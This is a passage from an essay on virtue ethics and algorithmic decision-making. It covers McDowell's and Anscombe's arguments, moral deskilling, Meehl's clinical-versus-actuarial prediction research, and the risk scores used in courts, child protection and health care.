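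Suppose a clerk could make the queue laugh by repeating a man's answer aloud. If twenty people each gained one unit of well-being and the man lost 15, a plain sum would favour the joke by 5. A consequentialist can reply that he would lose far more than 15, or that offices where clerks make such jokes do harm in the long run. A decent clerk doesn't need either reply, because she wouldn't count the laughter as a reason to repeat the answer.

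McDowell's claim that virtue silences competing reasons, rather than outweighing them, is a strong one. Many brave people would say that they had a good reason to run and stayed anyway. A programmer could also imitate silencing by giving the queue's laughter a weight of zero. But she would have to specify when to do this, since a joke that puts a nervous claimant at ease is good, and McDowell thinks no list of such conditions is ever complete.

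### Why no rulebook is complete

The uncodifiability of virtue is the idea that a virtuous person's knowledge does not consist of rules from which, given the facts of a situation, she could deduce what to do. McDowell argues that however carefully someone drew up such rules, cases would arise in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind. For example, a rule that clerks must ask medical questions in private works until a claimant is afraid to be alone in a room with a male clerk. If the rule is amended to exempt frightened claimants, someone may pretend to be frightened to jump the queue.

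McDowell argues that moral decisions can be consistent with one another without a formula, and he uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2 does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and insists that he is going on as before. Everything he did up to 1000 is compatible with this. Other people can rely on each other to write 1002 because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and no rule stated in words can replace that sense. McDowell argues that if even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement is no less rational for depending on it openly.

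This argument removes an objection to uncodifiability but doesn't establish it. To establish it, McDowell relies on his readers to agree that any code would go wrong somewhere, which he thinks should be plain to anyone without prejudice. Anscombe (1958) gives a further reason in *Modern Moral Philosophy*. If a grocer delivers potatoes that a customer ordered, she normally owes him the money. But unusual circumstances could always change this, and nobody can list them all in advance, because a further context can always change the significance of the earlier ones. We can decide whether a particular debtor's delay in paying is unjust only by considering what is reasonable, and we can explain "reasonable" only by giving a few examples.

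Anscombe accepts at least one rule without exceptions. She holds that it is always unjust to have a court punish a man for something he clearly did not do, which rules out the sheriff's plan to frame an innocent man to prevent riots. Other virtue theorists accept more rules. They hold that a rule can identify something that always counts against an act, such as breaking a promise, while a wise person judges how much it counts in each case. They argue that only McDowell's own conception of virtue implies that no set of rules can capture what virtue requires.

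It is also unclear which algorithms the argument affects. *Virtues and rules* describes attacks on "algorithmic" rules in ethics as one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. Many of these attacks concern rules that somebody wrote down, and the Allegheny presets are rules of this kind. The model behind the score is different because it is built from past cases, and McDowell thinks that people also learn virtue from examples. But the finished model is a fixed formula that uses a fixed list of facts, and a case may depend on a fact that isn't on the list, such as that a grandmother moved in last week.

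If McDowell is right that every formula sometimes fails, an agency has a reason to let somebody override the formula it uses. But people sometimes fail too, and uncodifiability doesn't imply that they fail less often than formulas do or that their overrides will be any good.

### From "humiliating" to a satisfaction score

Two clerks who agree on every rule may still describe the same man differently, and most of the words they use express thick concepts. Bernard Williams, who argued against Smart's utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, introduced the term in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he held that the world guides how we use these concepts and that their use guides action. For example, an act is selfish only if the person put himself ahead of others to some significant degree, and if he did, that often gives someone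 a reason to act.

Now suppose the benefits office buys software that predicts how claimants will rate their visit out of 5. It predicts 4.2 for interviews at the open counter, which are quick, and 3.9 for interviews in a private room, which involve a longer wait. The manager keeps the counter and stops asking whether it is humiliating, without having settled the question. This can happen even if the prediction is perfectly accurate.

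A man who expects nothing better from a benefits office may rate his visit a 4 even though a clerk asked about his bladder in front of twenty strangers. Another may rate his a 2 because the heating was off. Calling the first man's treatment "humiliating" describes what the office did to him, so it also suggests what to change, whereas a manager could raise ratings by offering free coffee. The word also allows the man to complain and the office to answer him in a way that a rating doesn't. The clerk might say that she asks everyone the same question, and he might reply that she doesn't have to ask it in front of other people.

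A consequentialist might accept all this and propose that the office survey claimants about whether they felt humiliated, then predict their answers. This would be an improvement, and it would probably move the interviews into the private room. But people's feelings don't always match how they were treated. An arrogant man may feel humiliated when a clerk politely corrects him, and a patient with dementia may feel nothing when a nurse mocks her in front of visitors. To correct for such cases, somebody would have to go through the records and judge which treatment was humiliating, so the office would be relying on moral judgement to train the software meant to replace it.

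Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who agrees that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also agree that it is rude. If "humiliating" works the same way, the facts determine whether treatment is humiliating. Software would have to detect those facts to apply the word, but databases do not normally record whether an act shows a lack of respect, and a person needs much the same judgement to recognise this as to recognise rudeness.

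Foot's argument faces a further difficulty, which is a reason not to rely too much on thick concepts. By the same reasoning, anyone who agrees that something is an overt sexual display would have to agree that it is lewd, and therefore bad in a way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people accept the description but reject the condemnation, because they reject the sexual morality that "lewd" conveys. People can acquire a prejudice by learning to use a thick concept. If screeners learned "neglectful" from colleagues who disapproved of crowded homes, they could sincerely see neglect in every crowded home. Screeners can use a score without using the word, but the score can reflect the same prejudice if developers trained the model on removals ordered by judges who shared it. In either case, nobody can recognise the prejudice without asking what parents really owe their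 children.

### Anscombe's replacement for "morally wrong"

Some virtue ethicists reject parts of the existing moral vocabulary. Anscombe wanted philosophers to stop using "morally wrong" and the special moral sense of "ought". She thought these expressions came from a belief in divine law and stayed in use after that belief had faded, as if people still called each other criminals after abolishing and forgetting the criminal courts. In her view, the words kept their psychological force but no longer had a clear meaning without a lawgiver.

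Smart was just as suspicious of "wicked", but he would replace it with questions about effects. Anscombe would name the kind of fault, such as "untruthful", "unchaste" or "unjust". The manager would then ask whether it was unjust or unkind to question the man at the open counter, rather than whether it was wrong. Anscombe thought the answer to such a question would sometimes be clear at once. Both sides would therefore give up a moral category, and they disagree partly over whether its replacement should describe more precisely what a person did or predict what will follow.

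Anscombe also coined the word "consequentialism", as a term of criticism. She argued that consequentialists need a standard for deciding which cases are borderline, and that in practice they take it from their own society. This charge fits the Allegheny tool fairly well, since a model that predicts court-ordered removal reproduces whatever standard the local judges have been applying. But her own list includes "unchaste", the kind of word many people now reject, so her method also depends on conventional standards unless people can criticise the words they inherit.

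Anscombe leaves some room for estimates. A man normally has a right to his machine, but he may lose that right if blowing it up would divert a flood. Whether taking the machine is unjust then depends partly on what is likely to happen, so an engineer's forecast would inform that judgement. But she denies that a reasonable calculation of better consequences can always make an injustice just.

### Losing the practice

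Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, much as they learn a craft by practising it. Many adults get this practice largely at work, when they decide whom to hire, whether to approve a loan or how severely to punish. Some contemporary Aristotelians infer that software that takes over these decisions deprives people of the practice they need to acquire practical wisdom. On this view, even if the software were fairer than the people it replaced, they would still lose the habit of judging, perhaps in their private lives too.

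Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, resigned over a similar loss of discretion, though sentencing rules caused it rather than software. A man who had lost his job panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer gave him less than the minimum sentence and let him out during the day to work. He served his time and found a new job. The prosecution appealed, and a higher court insisted on the minimum. Forer imposed it and then resigned. Her case shows how mandatory rules can prevent a judge who has already learned to judge from using that skill. The argument from practice is mainly about later judges who never learn it.

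Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, borrows the term "deskilling" from sociologists who studied how automation devalued the practical knowledge of machinists and artisans. She argues that information technologies can also devalue moral skills, which people need before they can develop practical wisdom. She discusses automated weapons, new media and social robots. Vallor also thinks that technology could teach people new moral skills or improve old ones, but that market and cultural forces don't currently favour this. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Charles Ess extends the worry to language models.

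Some evidence about how likely people are to lose moral skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that after clinics in Poland introduced AI, their endoscopists detected growths in a smaller share of the examinations they did without it than before. This supports the idea that experienced professionals can lose a skill by relying on a machine, although a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes. Moral skill might fade more slowly than the technical skill of spotting growths, because people also practise moral judgement at home and among friends.

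A decline in moral judgement would be harder to measure than a decline in diagnostic skill. A laboratory can usually establish whether a piece of tissue is a growth, but researchers scoring a clerk's sense of what is humiliating would first need to agree on the right answers. A decline could therefore go unnoticed for years. The lack of clear answers also weakens the argument that people develop moral judgement through practice. A child-welfare screener who turns away a report may never find out what happened to the child. If nobody corrects her, thousands of decisions may make her more confident without improving her judgement.

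The risk also depends on how much of a person's judgement the estimate replaces. The child-welfare workers in Wildeman's study mostly kept to their own decisions, so they were probably still practising judgement, but a supervisor who confirms presets without reading them is not. An agency could preserve some of this practice by having screeners record their own view before they see the number, though this would take time, and a screener in a hurry might write very little.

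### Mistaking reckoning for judgement

People may also forget what judgement is while believing they still exercise it. In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum use "reckoning" for what computers do, which is to process data by calculation towards a preset goal. Judgement takes in the social and historical context and requires imagination, reflection and empathy. A person can use reckoning when judging, but reckoning alone does not include judgement. Moser and his colleagues fear that people who equate the two will let reckoning replace judgement.

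Moser and colleagues rely on the American philosopher John Dewey's claim that people form their standard of value while judging a situation, rather than bringing it ready-made. The clerk may have had no view about open counters until she saw the man look round, but a programmer has to state the values before the case arises. Moser and colleagues therefore doubt that building ethical principles into software keeps people in control, because the builders must first turn judgement into something a computer can calculate.

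They give watches and other devices that track the wearer's body as an everyday example. The software defines health by a set of measurements and encourages people to meet its targets, until "healthy" comes to mean having good numbers rather than feeling and living well. The same could happen at the benefits office. In the first year, the manager knows that 4.2 is only a predicted rating. A few years later, when she tells a visitor that the service is good, she means only that the rating is high.

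This is a plausible account of how an estimate displaces a moral question without anyone deciding that it should, but the examples show only that this can happen, not that it is inevitable. Dewey's claim may also be too strong. People often rightly apply settled values to new cases. For example, a nurse who already believes that patients may refuse treatment can apply that belief to a patient she has just met. And if judgement requires empathy by definition, no calculation can count as judgement, however good its results. That definition would not settle whether a machine could act for moral reasons.

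### Bias, time and shared wisdom

Critics can reply that the wise clerk is hypothetical, and that real professionals are often biased and inconsistent, as the Allegheny screeners were before they had the tool. Virtue ethicists can answer that wisdom is rare and takes effort, and that most offices give people little chance to acquire it. This is a fair defence of the ideal, but it weakens the argument from practice, because if most jobs don't make people wise, people lose less when software takes over the decisions.

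Families and claimants might object that decisions about them should not be used to improve a screener's character. If a formula would make fewer mistakes about their children, it seems unfair to subject them to more mistakes so that she can practise. Medicine accepts a limited version of this, since junior doctors learn on real patients, but under supervision and because future patients will need experienced doctors. An agency could defend practising judgement on similar grounds, because somebody has to recognise when the formula fails, and a person who has never judged a case may not be able to. This justifies leaving some decisions to people, but probably not all.

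Tools may also give staff more time for judgement. Hindocha and Badea (2021), in *Moral exemplars for the virtuous machine*, expect machine learning to reduce the workload of hospital staff and free them for more complicated tasks. For example, software can predict which patients are likely to miss an appointment and send them reminders. If a clerk no longer had to check addresses and dates, she might have ten minutes to talk with a claimant. But her employer might give her more claimants instead. Beginners also learn from routine cases, so a new clerk who saw only the hardest cases might learn more slowly or not at all.

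Wisdom may belong to groups as well as individuals. A ward team, an ethics committee or a court of appeal can notice what one tired person has missed. McDowell's own argument gives this some support, since he thinks that even the ability to continue a series depends on responses people share. If wisdom is collective, an estimate drawn from thousands of past cases could contribute to it, as an experienced colleague's memory does, and no single member would need to be very wise. But the group would still need members who notice things and are willing to speak up, because if everyone has learned to defer to the score, they have no judgements of their own to combine.

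### Clinicians as models for machines

Some virtue ethicists want to bring practical wisdom into the software. Hindocha and Badea propose that medical AI should learn from clinicians who serve as moral exemplars, people whose good character makes them worth imitating. They point out that designers have to write rules if they start from duties, or a value function if they start from consequences. Machine learning instead finds patterns in examples, and Hindocha and Badea think virtue ethics suits it because medical students also learn partly by watching experienced doctors. A machine could in principle learn good habits from good doctors without a full theory of what makes an action right.

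The proposal would have the software predict what a good doctor would decide in each case, instead of how long the patient will live on each treatment. This would address one complaint about outcome estimates, that they leave out the moral question.

Software can copy a doctor's decisions without copying the wisdom behind them. A hospital's records show that a doctor stopped chemotherapy, but probably not that she noticed the patient glance at his wife before agreeing to another round, and they don't show which considerations she never took seriously. Somebody also has to choose the exemplars. Hindocha and Badea mention that critics faulted Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, which was trained on data from an American hospital, because its recommendations often differed from those of doctors in Asia. One explanation is that the right treatment depends partly on culture and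 on what patients value. A model trained mostly on patients who wanted more chemotherapy might recommend it to someone who would rather have comfort and time at home. Hindocha and Badea would therefore make each patient's values an input to the software.

Hindocha and Badea also consider whether a well-trained machine could become the moral exemplar and make human exemplars redundant. They think it could not, because new treatments and diseases bring new moral problems, and the machine would need further training from people who had worked out how to handle them. But if the software had been making the ordinary decisions for twenty years, hospitals might have few doctors left with enough practice to teach it. Hindocha and Badea avoid this difficulty by treating the software as a tool like the stethoscope, which a good clinician consults and may distrust. A doctor who suspects from a scan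 that a patient's lung cancer has returned can order a biopsy before treating it, and they expect her to question an algorithm's output in the same way.

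## How formulas and professionals compare, alone and together

A doctor who distrusts a scan can order a biopsy and soon learn whether the scan was right, but parole boards and hotline screeners who suspect a score is wrong have no such test. They can only substitute their own judgement, and whether they should depends partly on how good that judgement is. Researchers have compared professionals with formulas for almost a century, and the formulas have nearly always done as well or better. However, these comparisons test only forecasting, which is one part of a professional's work.

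### Parole, grades and electroshock

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would violate parole. He listed 21 factors, including a man's age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were in the man's favour. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors offended again, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. One was correct for 85 percent of the men he expected to succeed and 30 percent of those he expected to fail, and another for 80 and 51 percent. Burgess predicted success for anyone with at least ten favourable factors, and was correct for 86 percent of the men he expected to succeed and 51 percent of those he expected to fail.

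Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give 3,000 cases and three psychiatrists where Recht gives 1,000 and two, and they trace the smaller number of cases to an error in an earlier book. They add that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. On both accounts, the psychiatrists left some men undecided, while the tally produced a prediction for everyone. But about half of the men the tally marked as bad risks kept to their parole. Burgess hoped his method would make parole more liberal, but a cautious board could have used the same figures to keep those men in prison.

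In later studies, the professionals had a bigger information advantage. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from the student's high-school record and an aptitude test. The counsellors had both, as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

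In 1941, Wittman studied 343 patients with schizophrenia who were about to have electroshock therapy. She rated each patient on 30 items and added up the ratings, using weights taken from earlier research. In the results that Grove and Meehl reproduce, her scale predicted the outcome correctly for about 81 percent of patients, and the hospital's psychiatrists did so for about 45 percent. Hospital staff also judged how well the treatment had worked, which probably made the psychiatrists' predictions look more accurate than they were. Many of the 30 items were psychiatric impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character, so the psychiatrists were supplying much of the evidence, but a simple weighted sum combined it better than they did.

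In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing clinical predictions with statistical ones. By "clinical" he meant any judgement that a specialist reaches informally, in her head. A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure that gives the same answer to anyone who applies it, and an actuarial rule is a mechanical rule based on how often things have happened in the past. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the statistical method equalled or beat the clinicians in every study in the book.

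### The meta-analyses

Meehl's book provoked much further research, partly from clinicians who hoped to prove him wrong. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour, containing 617 separate comparisons. It excluded studies in which the two methods judged different people, and some in which clinicians could skip difficult cases. In most of the remaining studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula, and they never had less.

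For each study, Grove and colleagues took the median difference in accuracy and counted one method as better only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60 percent correct against 50. (Recht gives the margin as five points, but Grove and Meehl's own example is ten.) The formula was better in 64 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64. On average the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. Recht also summarises a 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which covered 48 predictions. The statistical method was more accurate in 52 percent of them, the clinician was more accurate in 10 percent, and there was little difference in 38 percent.

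Grove and Meehl hoped to find a field in which clinicians excelled, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common. A few such results could easily arise by chance, particularly as the clinicians often had more information than the formula. Experience and professional training made little or no difference to how clinicians compared with the formula.

This last result poses a problem for the view that years of practice teach people to see what matters. At the least, it suggests that practice seldom makes people better forecasters than a formula. It is weaker evidence about practical wisdom, because nobody scored the clinicians on whether they treated people fairly or noticed that someone was ashamed.

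Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are cheap. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But an agency also loses no accuracy by relying on a professional who forecasts as well as the formula, and she may do other useful things during the conference, such as asking the patient what he wants.

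### Why averages favour the formula

Recht thinks these results should surprise nobody, because the rules of the contest nearly guarantee them. Each forecaster receives recorded data $x$ about each person and gives a forecast $p$. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule $S(p,y)$, chosen in advance, gives each forecast a penalty, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins.

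A method that uses only $x$ has to give the same forecast to everyone with the same data. The people therefore fall into groups. If $n_x$ of the $N$ people have data $x$, and the event happens to a fraction $q_x$ of them, the average penalty is

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big]$$

The best forecast for each group depends only on how often the event happens in that group and on the scoring rule.

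The Brier score, which forecasters use widely, makes the penalty $(p-y)^2$. For a single group with rate $q$, the average penalty works out as

$$q(p-1)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only if the forecast equals the group's rate. For example, if three of ten parolees with identical records will offend again, the first term is zero only if the forecaster gives each a 30 percent chance of reoffending.

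| Forecast for each man | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 or 0.5, at random | 0.25 |

A forecast of 0.3 scores better than a forecast of 0, even though 0 is exactly right for seven of the ten men and 0.3 for none. The last row may explain much of the professionals' poor record. Someone whose forecasts for identical men vary with her mood does worse than someone who always gives the group rate, even if her forecasts are correct on average. The Allegheny screeners were inconsistent with one another before they had the tool, which would have made them less accurate however much they knew about families.

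Recht calls the general result "metrical determinism", because once people agree on the data and the scoring rule, they have implicitly settled what the best forecast is. The proof assumes that the outcomes are already known. To forecast for new people, someone must estimate the rates from old cases and assume that the future will be similar. The proof also doesn't show that any particular formula beats any particular professional. A screener who knew every group's rate and always reported it would score as well as the best formula. In the meta-analyses, real professionals rarely managed this.

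### Choosing the score

Mathematics can't justify the choice of scoring rule. The parole board might want a yes or no for each of the same ten men, rather than a probability. If it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, it should predict that nobody will offend, since that makes three mistakes and predicting that all ten will offend makes seven. If it thinks that missing an offence is nine times as bad as wrongly suspecting a man, predicting no offences gets 27 penalty points and predicting offences by all ten gets 7, so it should predict that all ten will offend, even though the rate is still 0.3. A board could therefore agree with the statistician about the facts but reject his predictions because it disagreed with him about the relative harm of a crime and a needless year in prison.

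*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between doctors and diagnostic rules mostly to different thresholds for calling a result positive. It concludes that the better method for a given disease depends on the benefits and harms of correct and false diagnoses. A doctor who sends more patients for tests than the rule recommends may be no worse at estimating who is ill, only more worried about missing someone. A study that reports only how many patients each method got right would count her extra tests as errors.

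### The professor's broken leg

People who dislike formulas often say that an expert notices things that aren't in the data. Meehl agreed that this could happen. In his example, an actuarial table gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but anyone who knows that he has a broken leg this week should ignore the table.

The exception doesn't refute the proof, because the person who knows about the leg has more data. But it raises the question of how well people recognise exceptions. Suppose the professor goes to the cinema on 90 of 100 Fridays, and stays at home with a broken leg on two of the others. The table predicts that he will go every Friday, so it is right 90 times. A colleague who overrules it only on the two broken-leg Fridays is right 92 times. But if she also overrules it on ten other Fridays, for reasons such as a cold or a deadline, and he goes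 on nine of them, she is right only 84 times.

Meehl therefore wanted to count how often clinicians were right when they said that a case was different. If their exceptions proved less accurate than the table, he would ignore those exceptions, however confident the clinicians felt. His book ends with the words "always the actuary will have the final word". The meta-analysis gives some reason to think that many clinicians would fail this test. In most of the studies, they saw facts that the formula lacked, but these seldom made them more accurate than the formula.

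The test works because everyone can eventually see whether the professor went out. But a judge might give a nineteen-year-old a shorter sentence than his risk score suggests because she thinks someone so young is less to blame. She hasn't predicted anything. Whether he offends again doesn't change how blameworthy he was for the first offence, so it can't show whether she was right to be lenient. An official who counted her successes and failures, as Meehl proposed, would be measuring something she wasn't trying to achieve. The judge may still be wrong about how much youth excuses, but showing that would take a moral argument.

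### Limits on the claim

Meehl claimed less than his reputation suggests. According to Recht, he compared formulas with clinicians only on questions about the outcome of an action, where there were few possible answers and both had the same data. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. His comparison covers a parole board asking whether a man will reoffend within two years, but probably not one asking what sort of help he needs on release.

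A formula can perform badly even within those limits. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a widely used model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18 percent of all hospital patients. Recht adds that formulas go out of date as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they stop working well.

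Grove and Meehl had already considered the complaint that a formula from one clinic might fail in another. They thought it weak wherever the formula had a large lead, since the formula could lose half of that lead and still beat the local staff. They proposed counting hits and misses for a few hundred cases, which a supervised clerk could do. They also noticed that clinicians who demanded this check of a formula rarely demanded it of themselves. But failures like that of the sepsis model suggest that hospitals shouldn't assume a formula has a large lead before counting.

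Critics also object to applying group averages to individuals. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport wrote that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so, because his own life determines what he will do. Ten years later the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied to a similar complaint that if every patient were unique, doctors couldn't learn from their earlier patients either. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and one with five. He will play only once, but it would be absurd for him to say the odds don't concern him.

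This answers Allport well, but it doesn't cover everything people mean when they ask to be treated as individuals. The prisoner chooses his own revolver and wants only to survive, whereas a man before a parole board doesn't choose how the board weighs his freedom against the safety of strangers. He could accept that 30 percent of his group reoffends and still complain that the board asked about nothing else. Recht has a similar worry about officials losing their discretion, because a judge or a family doctor often considers benefits that the average score leaves out.

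### Using both

Grove and Meehl argue that statistics and judgement often disagree, in reply to the many clinicians who say there is no contest because they use the two together. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school can't both admit him and reject him.

The reply works against a committee that makes a rival forecast. But the committee might agree that the applicant would become a competent dentist and still reject him because he had forged a reference. The school would then be using the equation to forecast competence and the committee to judge honesty, which is consistent. When a committee departs from the equation, it is hard to tell whether it is making a rival forecast or a moral judgment, especially as people who dislike a forecast can easily find a principle that excuses them from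 following it.

Adding human judgement to a forecast can also make it worse, as it did for the colleague who imagined too many exceptions to the cinema table. A score that does little for an office's best screener could still help the weaker ones. If it brought them up to the level of the better ones, an office whose staff vary widely in skill would gain a good deal.

Better forecasts may also fail to produce better results. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. A Wisconsin system that alerted schools to pupils who might drop out seems to have had little or no effect. One difference may be that the Georgia students got advisers as well as predictions. A warning that a pupil is likely to drop out helps only if someone knows what to do and has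 time to do it.

In another trial that Liu and colleagues describe, software recommended to some caseworkers the employment programme that would probably help each jobseeker most, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. They may have thought the estimates were wrong, cared about something else, such as whether a mother could attend a course and collect her children from school, or disliked being told what to do. Their ignoring the advice is consistent with all of these reasons.

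### How a score changes what people weigh

Risk scores are now common in American courts. Liu and colleagues report that over 60 percent of the population lives in places that use them. New Jersey has required judges to consider a score since 2017, when it almost abolished cash bail, but judges still make the decision. Jurisdictions often introduce these tools alongside other reforms, so it is hard to know how much of any later change the tools caused.

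Experiments can isolate the effect of seeing a risk score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked more than two thousand members of the public to act as officials in one of two simulations, deciding whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score improved participants' estimates of risk, but it also changed how they used those estimates. In the court simulation, they became more sensitive to differences in risk. In the loan simulation, they became more averse to risk and approved less aid.

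A government that lends money for repairs usually wants repayment, but it also wants people to have sound roofs. If officials deny more loans after seeing a score for repayment risk but none for housing conditions, the score has changed the policy without anyone deciding to change it. The experiment can detect such a shift because it records participants' risk estimates as well as their decisions. It can't establish how much weight risk should have, so someone who thought the participants were too generous before they saw the score could welcome the result. Professional judges and loan officers might also react less strongly than volunteers because they have habits and colleagues.

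Judges in Virginia seem to have kept some of their own priorities after the state introduced risk scores for some felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending.

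If the only aim were to prevent crime, leniency toward young defendants would look like a large and persistent error. Stevenson and Doleac point out that courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because people regard the young as less culpable. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how often judges predict wrongly. This is probably the field's best example of judges still applying a moral category after receiving a risk score. The judges could see the scores, so they can't all have been unaware of the risk.

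However, the sentences alone don't prove that the judges were thinking about desert. Some may have believed that prison makes young people more likely to offend, a prediction that could be false. Others may have distrusted the score. Researchers could learn more by asking judges to write down their own risk estimates before sentencing. If a judge's estimate matched the score and she was still lenient, a mistaken forecast would not explain her leniency, but researchers would still have to ask whether she was thinking of blame or of the effects of prison.

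### Departures in child protection

Child-protection workers have also departed from scores, in one case with apparently good results. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomised whether workers saw an algorithmic score when they discussed a report. Children went to hospital with injuries less often when workers could see the score, even though the workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores.

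Injuries treated in hospital are a better test than removals in one respect, because a child-protection worker doesn't decide whether they happen. The result suggests that when workers departed from the score, they weren't, on the whole, making mistakes that left children in danger. But the trial randomised only access to the score, so it can't establish why a worker disagreed with the score in a particular case. A worker may have paid more attention to the details of the allegation once the score had summarised the family's history. Her advantage would then have come from extra information, as with the broken leg.

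Interviews can get closer to people's reasons. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed child-welfare workers in Allegheny County for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They found that workers were often concerned with a child's immediate safety, whereas the model predicts an event up to two years away. A worker who screens out a report with a high score may therefore agree that a court could remove the child next year but see nothing in today's call that warrants a visit. She is judging something different from what the model predicts, though her judgment is still partly a prediction. Interviews depend on what people are willing and able to say, and a worker who made a careless decision has a reason to describe it afterwards as a matter of principle.

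For a time, a technical fault made the Allegheny tool calculate some of its inputs wrongly, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compared these scores with the ones the tool should have displayed. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores were wrong. The researchers could recognise many of these departures as corrections of a bad forecast because they had the correct scores for comparison, which nobody has for judgements about what parents owe a child.

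Agreement among screeners might serve as a partial substitute. In their work on expert consistency, De-Arteaga and colleagues wanted to know which judgements screeners share, but the county's records contain only one screener's decision on each report. They trained a model to predict the screeners' decisions, then estimated how strongly each screener's past decisions influenced each prediction. Where a prediction was confident and that confidence didn't depend on just one or two screeners, they inferred that most screeners would have agreed. They then trained a second model on the screeners' decisions in those cases and on the recorded outcomes in the rest.

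De-Arteaga and colleagues found families whom screeners consistently treated as high-risk although a model that predicted removal did not. A history of drug use, for instance, might persuade most screeners to send someone to investigate even if they didn't expect a court to take the child. Because the screeners agreed with each other, their departures from the model are probably not all the random inconsistency that worsens a Brier score. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts can also agree because they share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, and that the data alone can't rule this out. If everyone in an office distrusts parents with a past drug conviction, their decisions will be consistent whether or not the distrust is justified.

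## Moral choices made in building an outcome estimate

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that anyone who optimises has already made value judgements. Before a computer can search for the best decision, somebody has to give it a goal, a set of options and a set of limits, and whatever they leave out can't affect the answer. Wang and colleagues think much of the appeal of predictive tools comes from the hope that they are more neutral than people, since they seem to take the politics out of policymaking. On that view, the best policy is whichever rule predicts the outcome most accurately. An office whose screeners all distrust parents with old drug convictions, for example, might hope that a score would be more neutral because it reflects only how often something happened to similar families.

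People who build an outcome estimate decide whose outcomes to count, which event to predict, how far ahead to look and what to assume about the treatment people will get. Somebody then decides how high the number must be before anyone acts on it. Outsiders can rarely see these choices in commercial software. One exception is a score that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the score's inputs and target, and to the later records of nearly 50,000 patients at a large academic hospital.

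### Who is in the calculation

The extra care consists of dedicated nurses, additional appointments and other help for patients with complicated illnesses. There isn't enough for everyone, so the score ranks patients using the previous year's insurance claims. People without insurance make no claims, so they aren't ranked. Relatives who look after a patient when no nurse does are also left out. The ranking treats the number of nurses as fixed, so hiring more isn't one of the options compared. Laufer and colleagues warn that a model compares only the options somebody has listed.

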